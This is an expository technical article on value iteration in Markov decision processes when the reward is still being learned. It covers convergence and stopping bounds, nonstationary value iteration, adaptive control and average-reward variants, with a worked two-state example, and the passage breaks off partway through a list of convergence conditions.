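# Value iteration when the reward is still being learned

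## Value iteration and what it means for a reward to be unknown

Value iteration is an algorithm for finding the best plan when choices follow one another and chance affects their results. It gives each possible situation an estimate of how much reward a good plan could collect from there, then improves these estimates in repeated rounds until they barely change. Richard Bellman published it in 1957, though Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games already contained it as a special case.

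Value iteration needs to know the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to the next, and the reward for each action. Often the reward is unknown. The operator of a delivery robot may have good data on how long each route takes and how often a corridor is blocked, but no figure for how bad a late parcel is compared with a scratched floor. A person or some other source then has to provide information about the reward, which can happen before the rounds of planning, between them or while they run.

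### States, policies and sweeps

The model behind value iteration is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and below 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its size. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

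V^π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t when the process starts in s and follows policy π. The optimal value V(s) is the highest value that any policy reaches from s.

A policy may in principle depend on the whole history. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, from a set of online lecture notes, contains the proof that the current state is enough. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation,

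V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) },

with the sum running over the next states s′, and any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal. Such a policy is "greedy" with respect to V. So it suffices to find V.

Value iteration finds V by repeatedly updating a table of values with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Substituting any table v into the right-hand side gives a new value for state s. This update of one state is a backup, and a round of backups over all states is a sweep. The Bellman operator T maps a table v to the table Tv that one sweep produces. The algorithm starts from some v₀, usually all zeros, and computes vₙ₊₁ = Tvₙ. With S states and A actions, a sweep takes on the order of S²A arithmetic operations.

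The running example is a small MDP with two states, s0 and s1. In s0, the action "stay" gives reward r2 and leads back to s0, while "go" gives reward r1 and leads to s1. In s1, the only action gives reward r3 and leads back to s1. Let r1 = 0, r2 = w, r3 = 1 and γ = 0.9. Starting from s0, always staying is worth w(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10w, and going immediately is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. For w = 0.5, the sweeps run as follows.

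| Sweep | "stay" in s0 | "go" in s0 | New value of s0 | New value of s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.355 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 2.039 | 2.439 | 2.439 | 3.439 |
| Limit | 8.6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

For the first two sweeps, "stay" has the higher estimated value, because the reward of s1 has not yet propagated back to s0. From the third sweep on, "go" has the higher estimated value, although the estimates are still far from their limits at that point.

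### Why the sweeps converge, and when to stop

Write ‖u − v‖ for the largest difference between two tables in any state (the maximum norm). The Bellman operator is a γ-contraction in this norm, meaning that ‖Tu − Tv‖ ≤ γ‖u − v‖ for all u and v. The proof takes a few lines. Fix a state s and let a be the best action there according to u. Under v the same action yields at most Tv(s), so

Tu(s) − Tv(s) ≤ [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) u(s′)] − [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)]
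= γ Σ P(s′|s,a) (u(s′) − v(s′)) ≤ γ‖u − v‖.

Exchanging u and v gives the same bound with the opposite sign. The reward cancels in the derivation, so the contraction factor is γ for any reward. A planner that changes the reward between sweeps therefore changes the table of values toward which the sweeps contract, but not the contraction factor.

Since V = TV, each sweep shrinks the distance to V by at least the factor γ, and n sweeps give

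‖vₙ − V‖ ≤ γⁿ‖v₀ − V‖.

With γ = 0.9, cutting the error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps, because 0.9⁶⁶ is just under 0.001. With γ = 0.99 it takes 688. Szepesvári (2023), in *Dynamic Programming*, calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. The number of sweeps needed for a fixed accuracy grows roughly in proportion to it.

Ronald Howard showed in 1960 that γ is the worst-case rate and that some problems attain it. The running example does, since the value of s1 is short by exactly 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n sweeps. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues, 2025) proves that convergence is strictly faster when the optimal policy can lead from every state to every other and does not lock the process into a fixed cycle. The speedup has to be in the differences between state values, because an equal error in every state still shrinks by a factor of exactly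 γ per sweep. Such an error changes no decision, since it raises or lowers the values of all actions equally.

The geometric bound contains the unknown V, so a practical stopping rule has to work with something observable, namely the change from one sweep to the next. Suppose the algorithm has just computed vₙ₊₁, and let π be greedy with respect to it. Write T_π for a sweep that uses the actions of π instead of maximising; it too is a γ-contraction, with V^π as its fixed point. Because π is greedy, T_π vₙ₊₁ = Tvₙ₊₁, and so

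‖V^π − vₙ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖T_π V^π − T_π vₙ₊₁‖ + ‖Tvₙ₊₁ − Tvₙ‖ ≤ γ‖V^π − vₙ₊₁‖ + γ‖vₙ₊₁ − vₙ‖.

Collecting terms, V^π lies within γ/(1−γ) times the last change of vₙ₊₁. The same steps with V in place of V^π put V within that distance too. Tel Aviv University's *Correctness of Value Iteration Algorithm* derives the usual rule from this: stop when

‖vₙ₊₁ − vₙ‖ < ε(1−γ)/(2γ).

The computed values are then within ε/2 of the optimal values, and the greedy policy is ε-optimal, meaning that its value in every state is less than ε below the optimal value.

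Szepesvári proves a stricter rule, with a threshold smaller by a further factor of 1−γ. His proof uses the fact that a policy that is greedy with respect to any table v loses at most 2γ‖v − V‖/(1−γ). RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* credits this bound to Singh and Yee (1994) and gives an example that attains it, so the bound is sharp for arbitrary v. The direct argument above avoids the extra factor because it considers only tables that value iteration produces. Szepesvári also gives a sweep count that depends on the rewards only through the largest absolute reward, so someone who knows only that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 can fix it in advance.

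In the running example with w = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the usual rule stops after 51 sweeps and Szepesvári's stricter one after 73, while the number of sweeps he computes in advance is 72. All three are more than this example needs, since the greedy choice was already correct by the third sweep. Mustafin and colleagues list another criterion, based on the spread of the changes, which is the largest change in any state minus the smallest. If the spread is at most ε(1−γ)/γ, the greedy policy is ε-optimal. In the fourth sweep the values of both states rise by 0.729, so the spread is zero and the algorithm can stop.

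### What can be unknown about a reward

From here on, the transition probabilities are known unless otherwise stated, and the reward is unknown. The unknown part may be a whole table, with one number for each state-action pair. Using a table requires no assumptions about the reward's structure, but it leaves the most to learn.

We can reduce the number of unknowns by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θₖφₖ(s,a). The features φ might be minutes of delay, energy used and number of scratches, and only the k weights θ are unknown. The reward parameter is whatever set of unknown numbers determines the reward, in this case the weights.

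Alternatively, the rewards may be given only as ordered classes, without numbers. The robot's designer can say that a scratched floor is worse than a late parcel, and a late parcel worse than a punctual one, without specifying by how much.

RL Theory shows that a policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. This identity covers all of these cases. Adding up the counts for each kind of reward gives the policy's count vector, which does not depend on the size of the rewards. Starting in s0, always staying has the count vector (0, 10, 0) for the rewards (r1, r2, r3), so its value is 10·r2. Going at once has (1, 0, 9), so its value is r1 + 9·r3. The planner can compute both vectors without the reward values. The better policy then depends only on whether 10·r2 exceeds r1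 + 9·r3, and the order r1 < r2 < r3 does not determine this. Methods for ordered classes update count vectors in each sweep and ask a person when the order does not settle a comparison.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant α and then adding a constant c does not change the ranking of policies, so the optimal policies stay the same. Every policy collects α times its old reward plus c at every step, and since c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ), its value becomes αV^π(s) + c/(1−γ). University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2026) includes this as an exercise, along with the result that a policy that loses at most ε under the transformed reward loses at most ε/α under the original. An accuracy target therefore means little until the scale of the reward is fixed. Adding c preserves the ranking only because every policy collects it forever; in a task that can end early, a positive c would favour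 policies that prolong the task.

This freedom removes two unknowns from the running example. If r1 < r3, we can shift and rescale the rewards so that r1 becomes 0 and r3 becomes 1. The only remaining unknown is the rescaled value of r2, w = (r2 − r1)/(r3 − r1). With the three classes in known order, w lies between 0 and 1, and the optimal policy depends only on whether w exceeds 0.9.

The constant α must be positive. With α = 0, all rewards are equal and every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is compatible with any behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same point about the zero reward, crediting it to Ng and Russell (2000). This is a persistent difficulty in inferring rewards from actions.

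### How much a wrong reward costs

Suppose a planner uses an estimate r̂ that differs from the true reward r by at most δ for every state and action. Hats mark values under the estimate. For a fixed policy the error is easy to bound, because both sums run over the same random path and differ by at most δ at each step:

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ).

The same bound holds for the optimal values. If π is optimal for r, then V(s) = V^π(s) ≤ V̂^π(s) + δ/(1−γ) ≤ V̂(s) + δ/(1−γ), and swapping r and r̂ gives the other direction.

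Now let π̂ be optimal for the wrong reward, and ask what it loses under the true one. Adding and subtracting the estimated values of both policies splits the loss into three differences:

V^π − V^π̂ = (V^π − V̂^π) + (V̂^π − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The outer differences are at most δ/(1−γ) each. The middle one is at most zero, since π̂ is the best policy under r̂. The loss is therefore at most 2δ/(1−γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives this decomposition for models that may also be wrong about transitions. With exact transitions, its bound on the error in a fixed policy's value reduces to δ/(1−γ), which the paper shows is tight. If planning is approximate and π̂ is only ε-optimal for r̂, the middle difference is at most ε and the total loss is at most 2δ/(1−γ) + ε.

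There is another way to bound the shift in optimal values, and it fits a reward that changes during the computation. Let T̂ be the Bellman operator with r̂ in place of r. Applied to the same table, T and T̂ give results at most δ apart, so

‖V − V̂‖ ≤ ‖TV − T̂V‖ + ‖T̂V − T̂V̂‖ ≤ δ + γ‖V − V̂‖,

which again yields δ/(1−γ). The lecture notes *Model approximation* have the general version, with the one-step mismatch between two models in the place of δ. Read sweep by sweep, the inequality means that each sweep with a wrong reward adds an error of at most δ, while the discount shrinks the errors of earlier sweeps.

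The factor 2 is necessary, as the running example shows with w = 0.8. Going is then worth 9 and staying 8. Suppose every estimate is off by 0.05 in the direction that favours staying, giving −0.05 for r1, 0.85 for r2 and 0.95 for r3. Both policies then appear to be worth 8.5, and a planner that breaks the tie in favour of staying loses 1, which is exactly 2 × 0.05/0.1.

Most errors lose less reward than that, and many lose none. Suppose r1 and r3 are known and only w is in doubt. If the true w is 0.88 and the estimate is 0.91, the planner stays and earns 8.8 instead of 9, a loss of 0.2 against a bound of 0.6. If the true w is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.85, the error is much larger and the bound rises to 7, but the actual loss is zero because both values are below the threshold of 0.9. The bound depends only on the size of the error, not on whether the estimate and the true value fall on opposite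 sides of the threshold. Finding that threshold requires planning, which is the main reason to let planning guide the learning.

### Three schedules and four sources

The simplest schedule is to collect information until the reward estimate is good enough, freeze the estimate, and run value iteration as if it were the true reward. Planning on an estimate as if it were true is called certainty equivalence. The same approach is common for unknown transitions. Kevin Jamieson's lecture slides at the University of Washington present it as "Estimate P, Then Plan": sample every state-action pair N times, use the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solve the resulting MDP. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, prove that this method attains optimal sample rates in several long-run average-reward settings without prior knowledge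 of how hard the problem is.

The weakness of learning rewards before planning is that nobody knows in advance how accurate the estimates must be. Suppose that noisy readings of r2 between 0 and 1 are available and that the plan may lose at most 0.1. The general bound then requires an estimate of w within 0.005. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expectation, about 74,000 readings give this accuracy with 95% confidence. Far fewer can settle the choice, but only if we know that it changes at w = 0.9. If w is in fact 0.5, for example, 47 readings are enough, at the same confidence, to place the whole interval of plausible values below 0.9. (Someone who checks after every reading needs somewhat more, since each check is another chance to be misled.)

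A planner can also solve the problem again after each reward update. It then always has an optimal plan for its current estimate and can identify which remaining uncertainties about the reward would change that plan. Each update requires a full run of value iteration, though the old values make a good starting point. If an update changes no reward by more than 0.01, then at γ = 0.9 the optimal values change by at most 0.1. Starting from all zeros, the initial error can be as large as 10, so starting from the old values saves up to about 44 sweeps.

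The remaining schedule is interleaving, in which knowledge of the reward changes between or during sweeps, so neither learning nor planning has to finish first. This avoids using sweeps to perfect values for an estimate that is about to change, and a comparison made during a sweep can determine what to learn next. But the guarantees above no longer apply directly, because the geometric bound and the stopping rules assume one fixed operator T. When the estimate is changing, a small difference in values between two sweeps may only mean that the estimate changed little in that interval. Whether the values converge depends on whether and how the estimates converge.

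The information itself can come from four sources:

- Samples are noisy readings of the reward for a state and action, which a simulator or a data set supplies and which the learner can average.
- Answers come from a person, the tutor, who says which of two rewards or combinations of rewards is better.
- Behaviour is a record of what someone else did in the same MDP, from which the learner infers a reward that would make those actions sensible.
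- Own experience is the reward that the learner collects while acting, so that finding out about a doubtful action means taking it and bearing the cost.

Any of these can narrow a set of possible rewards, refine a single estimate, or update a belief (a probability distribution over the reward parameter).

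## Sweeps that use the latest reward estimate

The most direct way to interleave learning and planning is to run each sweep of value iteration with the current reward estimate, starting from the previous sweep's values even if the estimate has changed. This is called nonstationary value iteration. Federgruen and Schweitzer (1978), in *Non-stationary Markov decision problems with converging parameters*, proposed it for MDPs whose rewards, transition probabilities and sets of available actions come from approximations that improve over time.

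The motive was to save computation. In one example, the operator of a reservoir decides how much water to release in each period, and the reward of a release is the benefit from sharing the water optimally among the users. Finding the optimal shares is itself an optimisation problem, which a numerical method solves only approximately. Solving all of these problems precisely before planning would be wasteful, because most actions turn out to be poor and their precise rewards are not needed. In another example, an engineer searches for both the best design of a system and the best policy to operate it. As the search converges on a design, the rewards converge to those of that design. The sweeps work the same way whether the better estimates come from a numerical method, a sample average or a person.

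### The error recursion

Let r̂ₙ be the reward estimate available after n sweeps, and let T̂ₙ be the Bellman operator with r̂ₙ in place of the true reward r. The next table is vₙ₊₁ = T̂ₙvₙ. Write e(n) = ‖vₙ − V‖ for the value error, and δ(n) for the reward error, which is the largest difference between r̂ₙ and r for any state and action. With known transition probabilities,

e(n+1) = ‖T̂ₙvₙ − TV‖ ≤ ‖T̂ₙvₙ − T̂ₙV‖ + ‖T̂ₙV − TV‖ ≤ γe(n) + δ(n).

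The first term comes from the contraction property, and the second from the earlier comparison of T̂ and T on the same table. (If the transition probabilities are estimates too, the inequality gains a term for the error they cause in the expected next value.) Applying the inequality n times gives

e(n) ≤ γⁿe(0) + δ(n−1) + γδ(n−2) + … + γⁿ⁻¹δ(0).

With γ = 0.9, an error in the reward estimate from 22 sweeps ago has less than a tenth of the weight of the same error made now. The speed at which the values converge depends on how δ(n) changes with n.

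If δ(n) tends to zero, so does e(n), however slow the learning is. Let A be the limit superior of e(n), the largest value it keeps returning to. The recursion gives A ≤ γA + 0, and since γ is below 1, A must be zero. This argument proves that e(n) converges but doesn't show how fast.

If δ(n) shrinks geometrically, with δ(n) ≤ Cρⁿ for some ρ below 1, the values also converge geometrically, at a rate set by the larger of ρ and γ. The reward errors contribute at most C|ρⁿ − γⁿ|/|ρ − γ| when ρ ≠ γ. When ρ = γ, the bound is nCγⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks slightly more slowly than γⁿ.

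The average of n independent readings typically has an error proportional to 1/√n. If each sweep adds one new reading of every doubtful reward, then δ(n) is about C/√n. For large n, the weights γᵏ become negligible before 1/√n changes much, so the sum is close to what it would be if every error equaled C/√n, and e(n) is at most about C/((1−γ)√n).

If δ(n) does not shrink to zero but eventually stays at or below some level δ̄, the value error is at most δ̄/(1−γ) in the limit, and more sweeps do not lower this bound.

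The table shows these cases for a problem with one state, one action, γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 1. The sweeps start from zero and every estimate is too low, so the errors all have the same sign and the recursion holds with equality.

| Reward error in sweep n | Value error for large n | Sweeps until error 0.1 | Sweeps until error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 0.9ⁿ | 44 | 66 |
| 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ | about 1.9 × 0.95ⁿ | 61 | 103 |
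| 0.1/√n | about 1/√n | about 110 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | never | never |

When rewards are sampled, planning soon stops being the main limit on accuracy. Even an exact solution of the MDP for the current reward estimate can have a value error of up to δ(n)/(1−γ), and single sweeps are almost as accurate.

The recursion also applies when the true reward drifts during the sweeps. If the true reward changes by at most d per sweep, the optimal values change by at most d/(1−γ) per sweep, and this amount is added to δ(n) on the right-hand side. The value estimates can therefore lag the optimal values by d/(1−γ)², even if the planner always knows the current reward exactly. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.001, the lag is 0.1, and the single-state problem attains it when the reward rises steadily.

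### A claim of geometric convergence that is too strong

Theorem 1 in Federgruen and Schweitzer's preprint is stronger. It states that in the discounted case the values converge to V geometrically, and according to the introduction, this requires no assumption about how the parameters converge. Federgruen makes the same claim in *Markovian Control Problems* (1983), a reprint of his 1978 dissertation.

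One state and one action are enough for a counterexample to geometric convergence. Suppose the true reward is 0, so that V = 0, and value iteration starts from v₀ = 0 and uses the reward estimate 1/n in sweep n. With γ = 0.9, the value error is 1.53 after 10 sweeps, 0.11 after 100 and 0.010 after 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 sweeps therefore reduces the error by a factor of only about eleven. Under geometric convergence, every sweep would multiply the error by some fixed factor below 1, and those 900 extra sweeps would leave almost no error.

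With one state, the values can converge geometrically only if the reward estimates do, so the failure is not limited to reward errors of 1/n. The difference vₙ₊₁ − V equals γ(vₙ − V) plus the signed reward error, so the size of the reward error is at most e(n+1) + γe(n). If e(n) were at most Kλⁿ for some λ below 1, the reward error would be at most K(λ+γ)λⁿ, which also shrinks geometrically.

The preprint's proof compares two tables from different sweeps by repeatedly applying the inequality ‖T̂ₙx − T̂ₙy‖ ≤ γ‖x − y‖. That inequality requires the same operator on both sides, but different sweeps use different rewards, and the argument appears to drop the terms for this difference. The tables still converge, because convergence follows from the recursion. They converge geometrically if the reward estimates do, which Federgruen and Schweitzer say happens in all their examples, but averages of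 noisy readings do not converge that fast.

The preprint's abstract says the convergence rate "is shown to be geometric" with and without discounting. Federgruen and Schweitzer changed this to "is determined" in the journal version, *Nonstationary Markov decision problems with converging parameters* (1981). The new wording would fit a corrected theorem, but an abstract is too short to establish that there was a correction.

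### Why a small change no longer means an accurate plan

Ordinary value iteration stops when a sweep changes the table by less than ε(1−γ)/(2γ). This rule can fail badly while the reward is still being learned. If the true w in the running example is 0.5 but the estimate is stuck at 0.95 because no new information has arrived, the values converge to 9.5 for s0 and 10 for s1. With ε = 0.1, the rule stops after 51 sweeps, the same number as with the correct reward. The resulting policy stays in s0 forever and earns 5, although going to s1 would earn 9.

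The stopping test can also succeed while the reward estimate is still changing. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.0005 per sweep in a single-state problem with γ = 0.9. The value's increase per sweep settles at 0.005, which is below the threshold of about 0.0056 for ε = 0.1. The test then succeeds after every sweep, even though the value rises by 5 over 1,000 sweeps.

Part of the guarantee remains. The proof of the rule uses only the last sweep, so the rewards in earlier sweeps do not matter. If the last change is below the threshold, and π is greedy with respect to vₙ₊₁ and the same estimate r̂ₙ, then π is ε-optimal for r̂ₙ. Under the true reward it can lose up to

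ε + 2δ(n)/(1−γ).

A planner therefore needs two tests, one for the table and one for the estimate. The sweeps provide the first, but the second needs a bound on δ(n), which has to come from the reward learning, for example from a confidence interval or from the range of rewards that a tutor's answers still allow. If the plan may lose 0.1 in total, split equally between the two errors, the earlier example needs about 295,000 readings instead of 74,000.

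Federgruen and Schweitzer point out that the error bounds, stopping tests and tests for discarding actions from ordinary value iteration carry over when the parameters have upper and lower bounds that converge to the true values. The planner can keep two value tables. One starts below V and uses the lowest rewards still possible, and the other starts above V and uses the highest. Raising the rewards or the values in a table never lowers the result of a backup, so V always lies between the two tables. If an action's upper value falls below the lower value of its state, the action cannot be optimal, and the planner can drop it permanently.

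Suppose we know only that w lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The lower table starts at 0 and the upper table at 10. The upper value of s0 falls from 10 through 9.7, 9.43 and 9.187 to 9, where it remains. The upper value of "stay" is then 0.7 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.8. From the second sweep on, the lower value of s0 after n sweeps is 9 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ. It exceeds 8.8 after 38 sweeps, which rules out "stay". The plan is now certain to be optimal, although we know w only to within an interval of width 0.3. Further readings of w are unnecessary, and avoiding them is the saving that Federgruen and Schweitzer had in mind for their reservoir.

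### When the policy becomes correct

The policy often becomes optimal long before the values are accurate. To measure how bad a single action is, let

Φ(s,a) = V(s) − [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)].

This is the loss from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a is optimal in s. Gordienko and Minjárez-Sosa call the corresponding function for costs the discrepancy function in *Adaptive Control for Discrete-Time Markov Processes with Unbounded Costs* (1998).

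The planner does not know V or r, so it chooses the action with the largest r̂ₙ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) vₙ(s′). This estimate is off by at most δ(n) + γe(n) for each action. In the worst case it is too high for the chosen action and too low for the best one, so the chosen action satisfies

Φ(s,a) ≤ 2(δ(n) + γe(n)).

A finite MDP has a smallest positive discrepancy, which is the gap between the best and second-best actions, not counting ties for best, in the state where that gap is smallest. Once the right-hand side is below this gap, the chosen action must have zero discrepancy. So if the reward estimates converge to the true reward, the greedy policy is optimal from some finite sweep onwards, and later errors in the values do not change that.

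In the running example with w = 0.5, "go" is worth 9 in s0. Staying for one step and then going is worth 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6, so the gap is 0.4. Suppose sweep n uses the estimate 0.5 + 0.5/√n for w. The inequality then guarantees the correct action from about sweep 630 on. When the sweeps are actually run, starting from zeros, "stay" looks better for the first six (in the sixth by 3.688 to 3.686), and "go" looks better from the seventh on. With the exact reward, the switch came at the third sweep. The guarantee is so much weaker because it allows for the case where every error counts against the best action.

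The planner cannot determine at which sweep its policy becomes optimal. Federgruen's dissertation discusses this problem for a known reward, where the number of sweeps needed depends on how far the second-best policy falls short of the best one, which nobody knows before solving the problem. A policy can come out of the first 50 sweeps and still be suboptimal, and an optimal policy can appear in one sweep, disappear and return later. He calls estimating the required number of sweeps an outstanding problem and names the elimination of suboptimal actions as the only available check. An unknown reward makes the estimation harder, because the number of sweeps then also depends on when the reward estimate will be accurate enough.

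When two actions are equally good, tiny errors decide which one looks better, and the choice may alternate forever. To recover all optimal actions, Federgruen accepts every action whose value is within a tolerance of the maximum, and shrinks the tolerance to zero more slowly than the errors. A tolerance of 1/n works when the errors shrink geometrically. With sampled rewards, the error shrinks only as 1/√n, so a tolerance of 1/n would eventually reject optimal actions, and one that shrinks more slowly than the error, such as n^(−1/4), is necessary.

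### Solving fully, sweeping once, and the methods in between

In adaptive control, unlike the cases so far, the process runs while the planner computes. At each stage, the controller updates its estimate of an unknown parameter, computes for a while, and then has to act. We therefore need to decide how much computation to do after each new estimate.

The classical approach applies certainty equivalence at every stage, solving the full problem again for each new estimate. This is the principle of estimation and control, which Hernandez-Lerma (1987), in *Approximation and Adaptive Control of Markov Processes*, credits to independent work by Kurano and Mandl. *A unified approach to adaptive control of average reward Markov decision processes* (1988) argues that computing the long-run optimal policy each time is often inefficient or impossible. Nonstationary value iteration instead does one sweep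 per stage, and the maximisation in that sweep also gives the next action.

*Adaptive policy-iteration and policy-value-iteration for discounted Markov decision processes* (1991) proposes intermediate methods. After each new estimate, the controller improves its policy once by choosing the greedy action in every state. It then computes the value of that policy, either exactly, by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, or approximately. An approximate version can use a few sweeps that follow the fixed policy. These sweeps don't compare actions, so each takes about S² operations instead of about S²A.

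The following rough estimates of computation are for 1,000 states and 10 actions, and don't assume that most transition probabilities are zero. The full solution starts from the old table after the reward estimate changes by 0.01 and continues until the value error is at most 0.001.

| Work after each new estimate | Operations at γ = 0.9 | Operations at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution by value iteration | 440 million (44 sweeps) | 6.9 billion (688 sweeps) |
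| One improvement, complete evaluation | about 340 million | about 340 million |
| One improvement, 20 evaluation sweeps | 30 million | 30 million |
| One sweep | 10 million | 10 million |

We can judge what the extra work achieves by asymptotic discount optimality, the usual standard for adaptive policies. A policy meets this standard if, from every starting state, the expected discrepancy E[Φ(sₜ,aₜ)] of the action at time t tends to zero as t grows. Ordinary optimality is too strict because a controller that starts out ignorant may make serious mistakes early on, when discounting gives rewards the most weight.

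Discrepancies add up to the total loss. Write Φₜ for Φ(sₜ,aₜ). Its expectation is E[V(sₜ)] − E[Rₜ] − γE[V(sₜ₊₁)], and if we multiply by γᵗ and sum over t, all the values except the first cancel:

V(s) − V^π(s) = E[Φ₀ + γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + …].

Asymptotic discount optimality therefore means that the future loss, discounted to the present stage, tends to zero. Earlier mistakes don't affect whether a policy meets this definition, even if their effects are permanent. Suppose w = 0.95 in the running example and the controller goes to s1 at the first step because of a bad estimate. It loses 0.5 and can never return to s0, but the policy still satisfies the definition because the only action in s1 has discrepancy zero.

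The 1991 paper reports that complete and incomplete evaluation both lead to asymptotically discount optimal policies. Gordienko and Minjárez-Sosa prove the same for the principle of estimation and control and for nonstationary value iteration, in a setting with infinitely many states and unbounded costs. Their unknown is the probability density of a random disturbance rather than the reward, but the core of their proof is still the recursion above. The error of the estimated density replaces δ(n), and the norm allows large values in costly states. *Nonstationary value-iteration and adaptive control of discounted semi-Markov processes* (1985) covers problems in which the time between decisions also varies.

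All of these methods meet the standard, so the choice between them depends on computation and speed of convergence. According to the 1991 paper, estimation and control is time-consuming and nonstationary value iteration converges more slowly. The difference in speed depends on the estimates. With a full solution, the value error is at most δ(n)/(1−γ), and the chosen action's discrepancy is at most 2δ(n)/(1−γ). With single sweeps, the discrepancy is at most 2(δ(n) + γe(n)). When δ(n) falls like 1/√n, e(n) is asymptotically at most δ(n)/(1−γ), and the two discrepancy bounds agree to leading order, so dozens of extra sweeps per reading barely improve the guarantee.

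Full solutions have an advantage when the estimate improves abruptly. If a tutor's answer settles the reward permanently, a controller that solves the problem again acts optimally at once, while one that uses single sweeps may act suboptimally until the old errors, which shrink by a factor γ per stage, are small enough. Often this delay is short. In the running example, suppose the table has converged to 9.5 and 10 under the wrong estimate 0.95, and the controller then learns that w is 0.5. In the next sweep "stay" still leads by 9.05 to 9, but in the following sweep "go" leads by 9 to 8.645.

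Estimates may also keep a permanent error, for instance because a tutor consistently overrates punctuality. The 1991 paper extends its results to systematic errors that do not vanish. Gordienko and Minjárez-Sosa allow a lasting imprecision in the choice of actions and show that the expected discrepancy is at most that imprecision in the limit. If the reward estimate settles at a wrong value within δ̄ of the truth, the final policy is optimal for that value and loses at most 2δ̄/(1−γ). If the estimate keeps fluctuating within the same range, 2δ̄/(1−γ) bounds only the discrepancy of each action, and summing over time bounds the total loss by 2δ̄/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9 and δ̄ = 0.01, the two bounds on the loss are 0.2 and 2. A learner that cannot remove its error should therefore at least average its estimates until they are steady.

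### Long-run average reward

Some applications have no natural discount factor, and the aim is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. The sweeps then use γ = 1, and the argument so far fails because the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction in the maximum norm. If two tables differ by the same constant in every entry, they still differ by that constant after a sweep. The values also grow without limit, by roughly the optimal average reward g in each sweep.

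We can still ask whether vₙ − ng converges when g is the same for every starting state. But the recursion becomes e(n+1) ≤ e(n) + δ(n), and reward errors now accumulate instead of fading. In a single-state problem with reward error 1/n, the accumulated error is about 7.5 after 1,000 sweeps and keeps growing like the logarithm of n. With error 1/√n it is about 62 after 1,000 sweeps. For this criterion Federgruen and Schweitzer assume from the start that all estimates converge geometrically. They then prove that whenever vₙ − ng converges, it does so geometrically. (In their general theorem g may depend on the starting state.)

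Even with a known reward, value iteration may cycle instead of converging. For example, if two states always lead to each other and give zero reward, a first value table of (1, 0) is followed by (0, 1), then (1, 0) again, and the values never settle. Federgruen and Schweitzer prevent this with Schweitzer's transformation, which mixes each transition with some probability of staying in the same state. This breaks the cycles without changing any policy's average reward.

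Hernandez-Lerma allows continuous states and actions and imposes an ergodicity condition, which roughly means that the influence of the starting state fades over time. The next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs must overlap by at least 1 − α, for one fixed α below 1. Under this condition, the Bellman operator contracts the span of the difference between two tables by the factor α. The span of a table is its largest entry minus its smallest, so adding a constant to every state's entry doesn't change it. The running example violates the condition because staying in s0 and staying in s1 never lead to the same next state.

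For nonstationary value iteration, Hernandez-Lerma also requires the reward errors to have a finite sum, δ(0) + δ(1) + δ(2) + … < ∞, and requires the same of the transition errors. Under these conditions, he proves that vₙ − ng converges up to a constant and that the resulting adaptive policy has the optimal average reward. Reward estimates averaged from samples do not meet this requirement, because their errors shrink like 1/√n, and the sum of 1/√n is infinite.

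Hubner (1991), in *Estimation and Adaptive Control of Span-Contracting Markov Decision Processes*, avoids this obstacle by tracking the span aₙ of the error instead of its size, since a good policy only needs the differences between state values to be right. His central lemma concerns a "disturbed contraction": if aₙ₊ₖ ≤ c·aₙ + bₙ for some fixed number of steps k and some c below 1, and bₙ tends to zero, then aₙ tends to zero. This is the discounted recursion with the span in place of the maximum norm. The estimates must converge to the truth, but they can do so at any speed, and the contraction may take several sweeps to appear. Under these conditions, nonstationary value iteration with one sweep per stage attains the optimal average reward. In the single-state problem, the accumulated error of 62 has span zero, so it does no harm.

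*Nonstationary value iteration in controlled Markov chains with risk-sensitive average criterion* later extends the scheme to risk-sensitive control. It covers chains with finitely many states when only convergent approximations to the costs and transition probabilities are available.

### Backups in any order

A full sweep can be wasteful when new information concerns only a few states. In the running example, a new estimate of w has no effect on s1, so once the value of s1 has converged, only s0 needs another backup. Asynchronous value iteration drops the sweeps and updates one state or a few states at a time, in any order. In 1993, Gullapalli and Barto, in *Convergence of Indirect Adaptive Asynchronous Value Iteration Algorithms*, proved that this still works when each backup uses the current estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities. For a finite discounted MDP, the values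 converge to V with probability one under three conditions:

- The same algorithm would converge if it used the true model, which in practice means that it never stops updating any state.
- Every action is taken in every state infinitely often.
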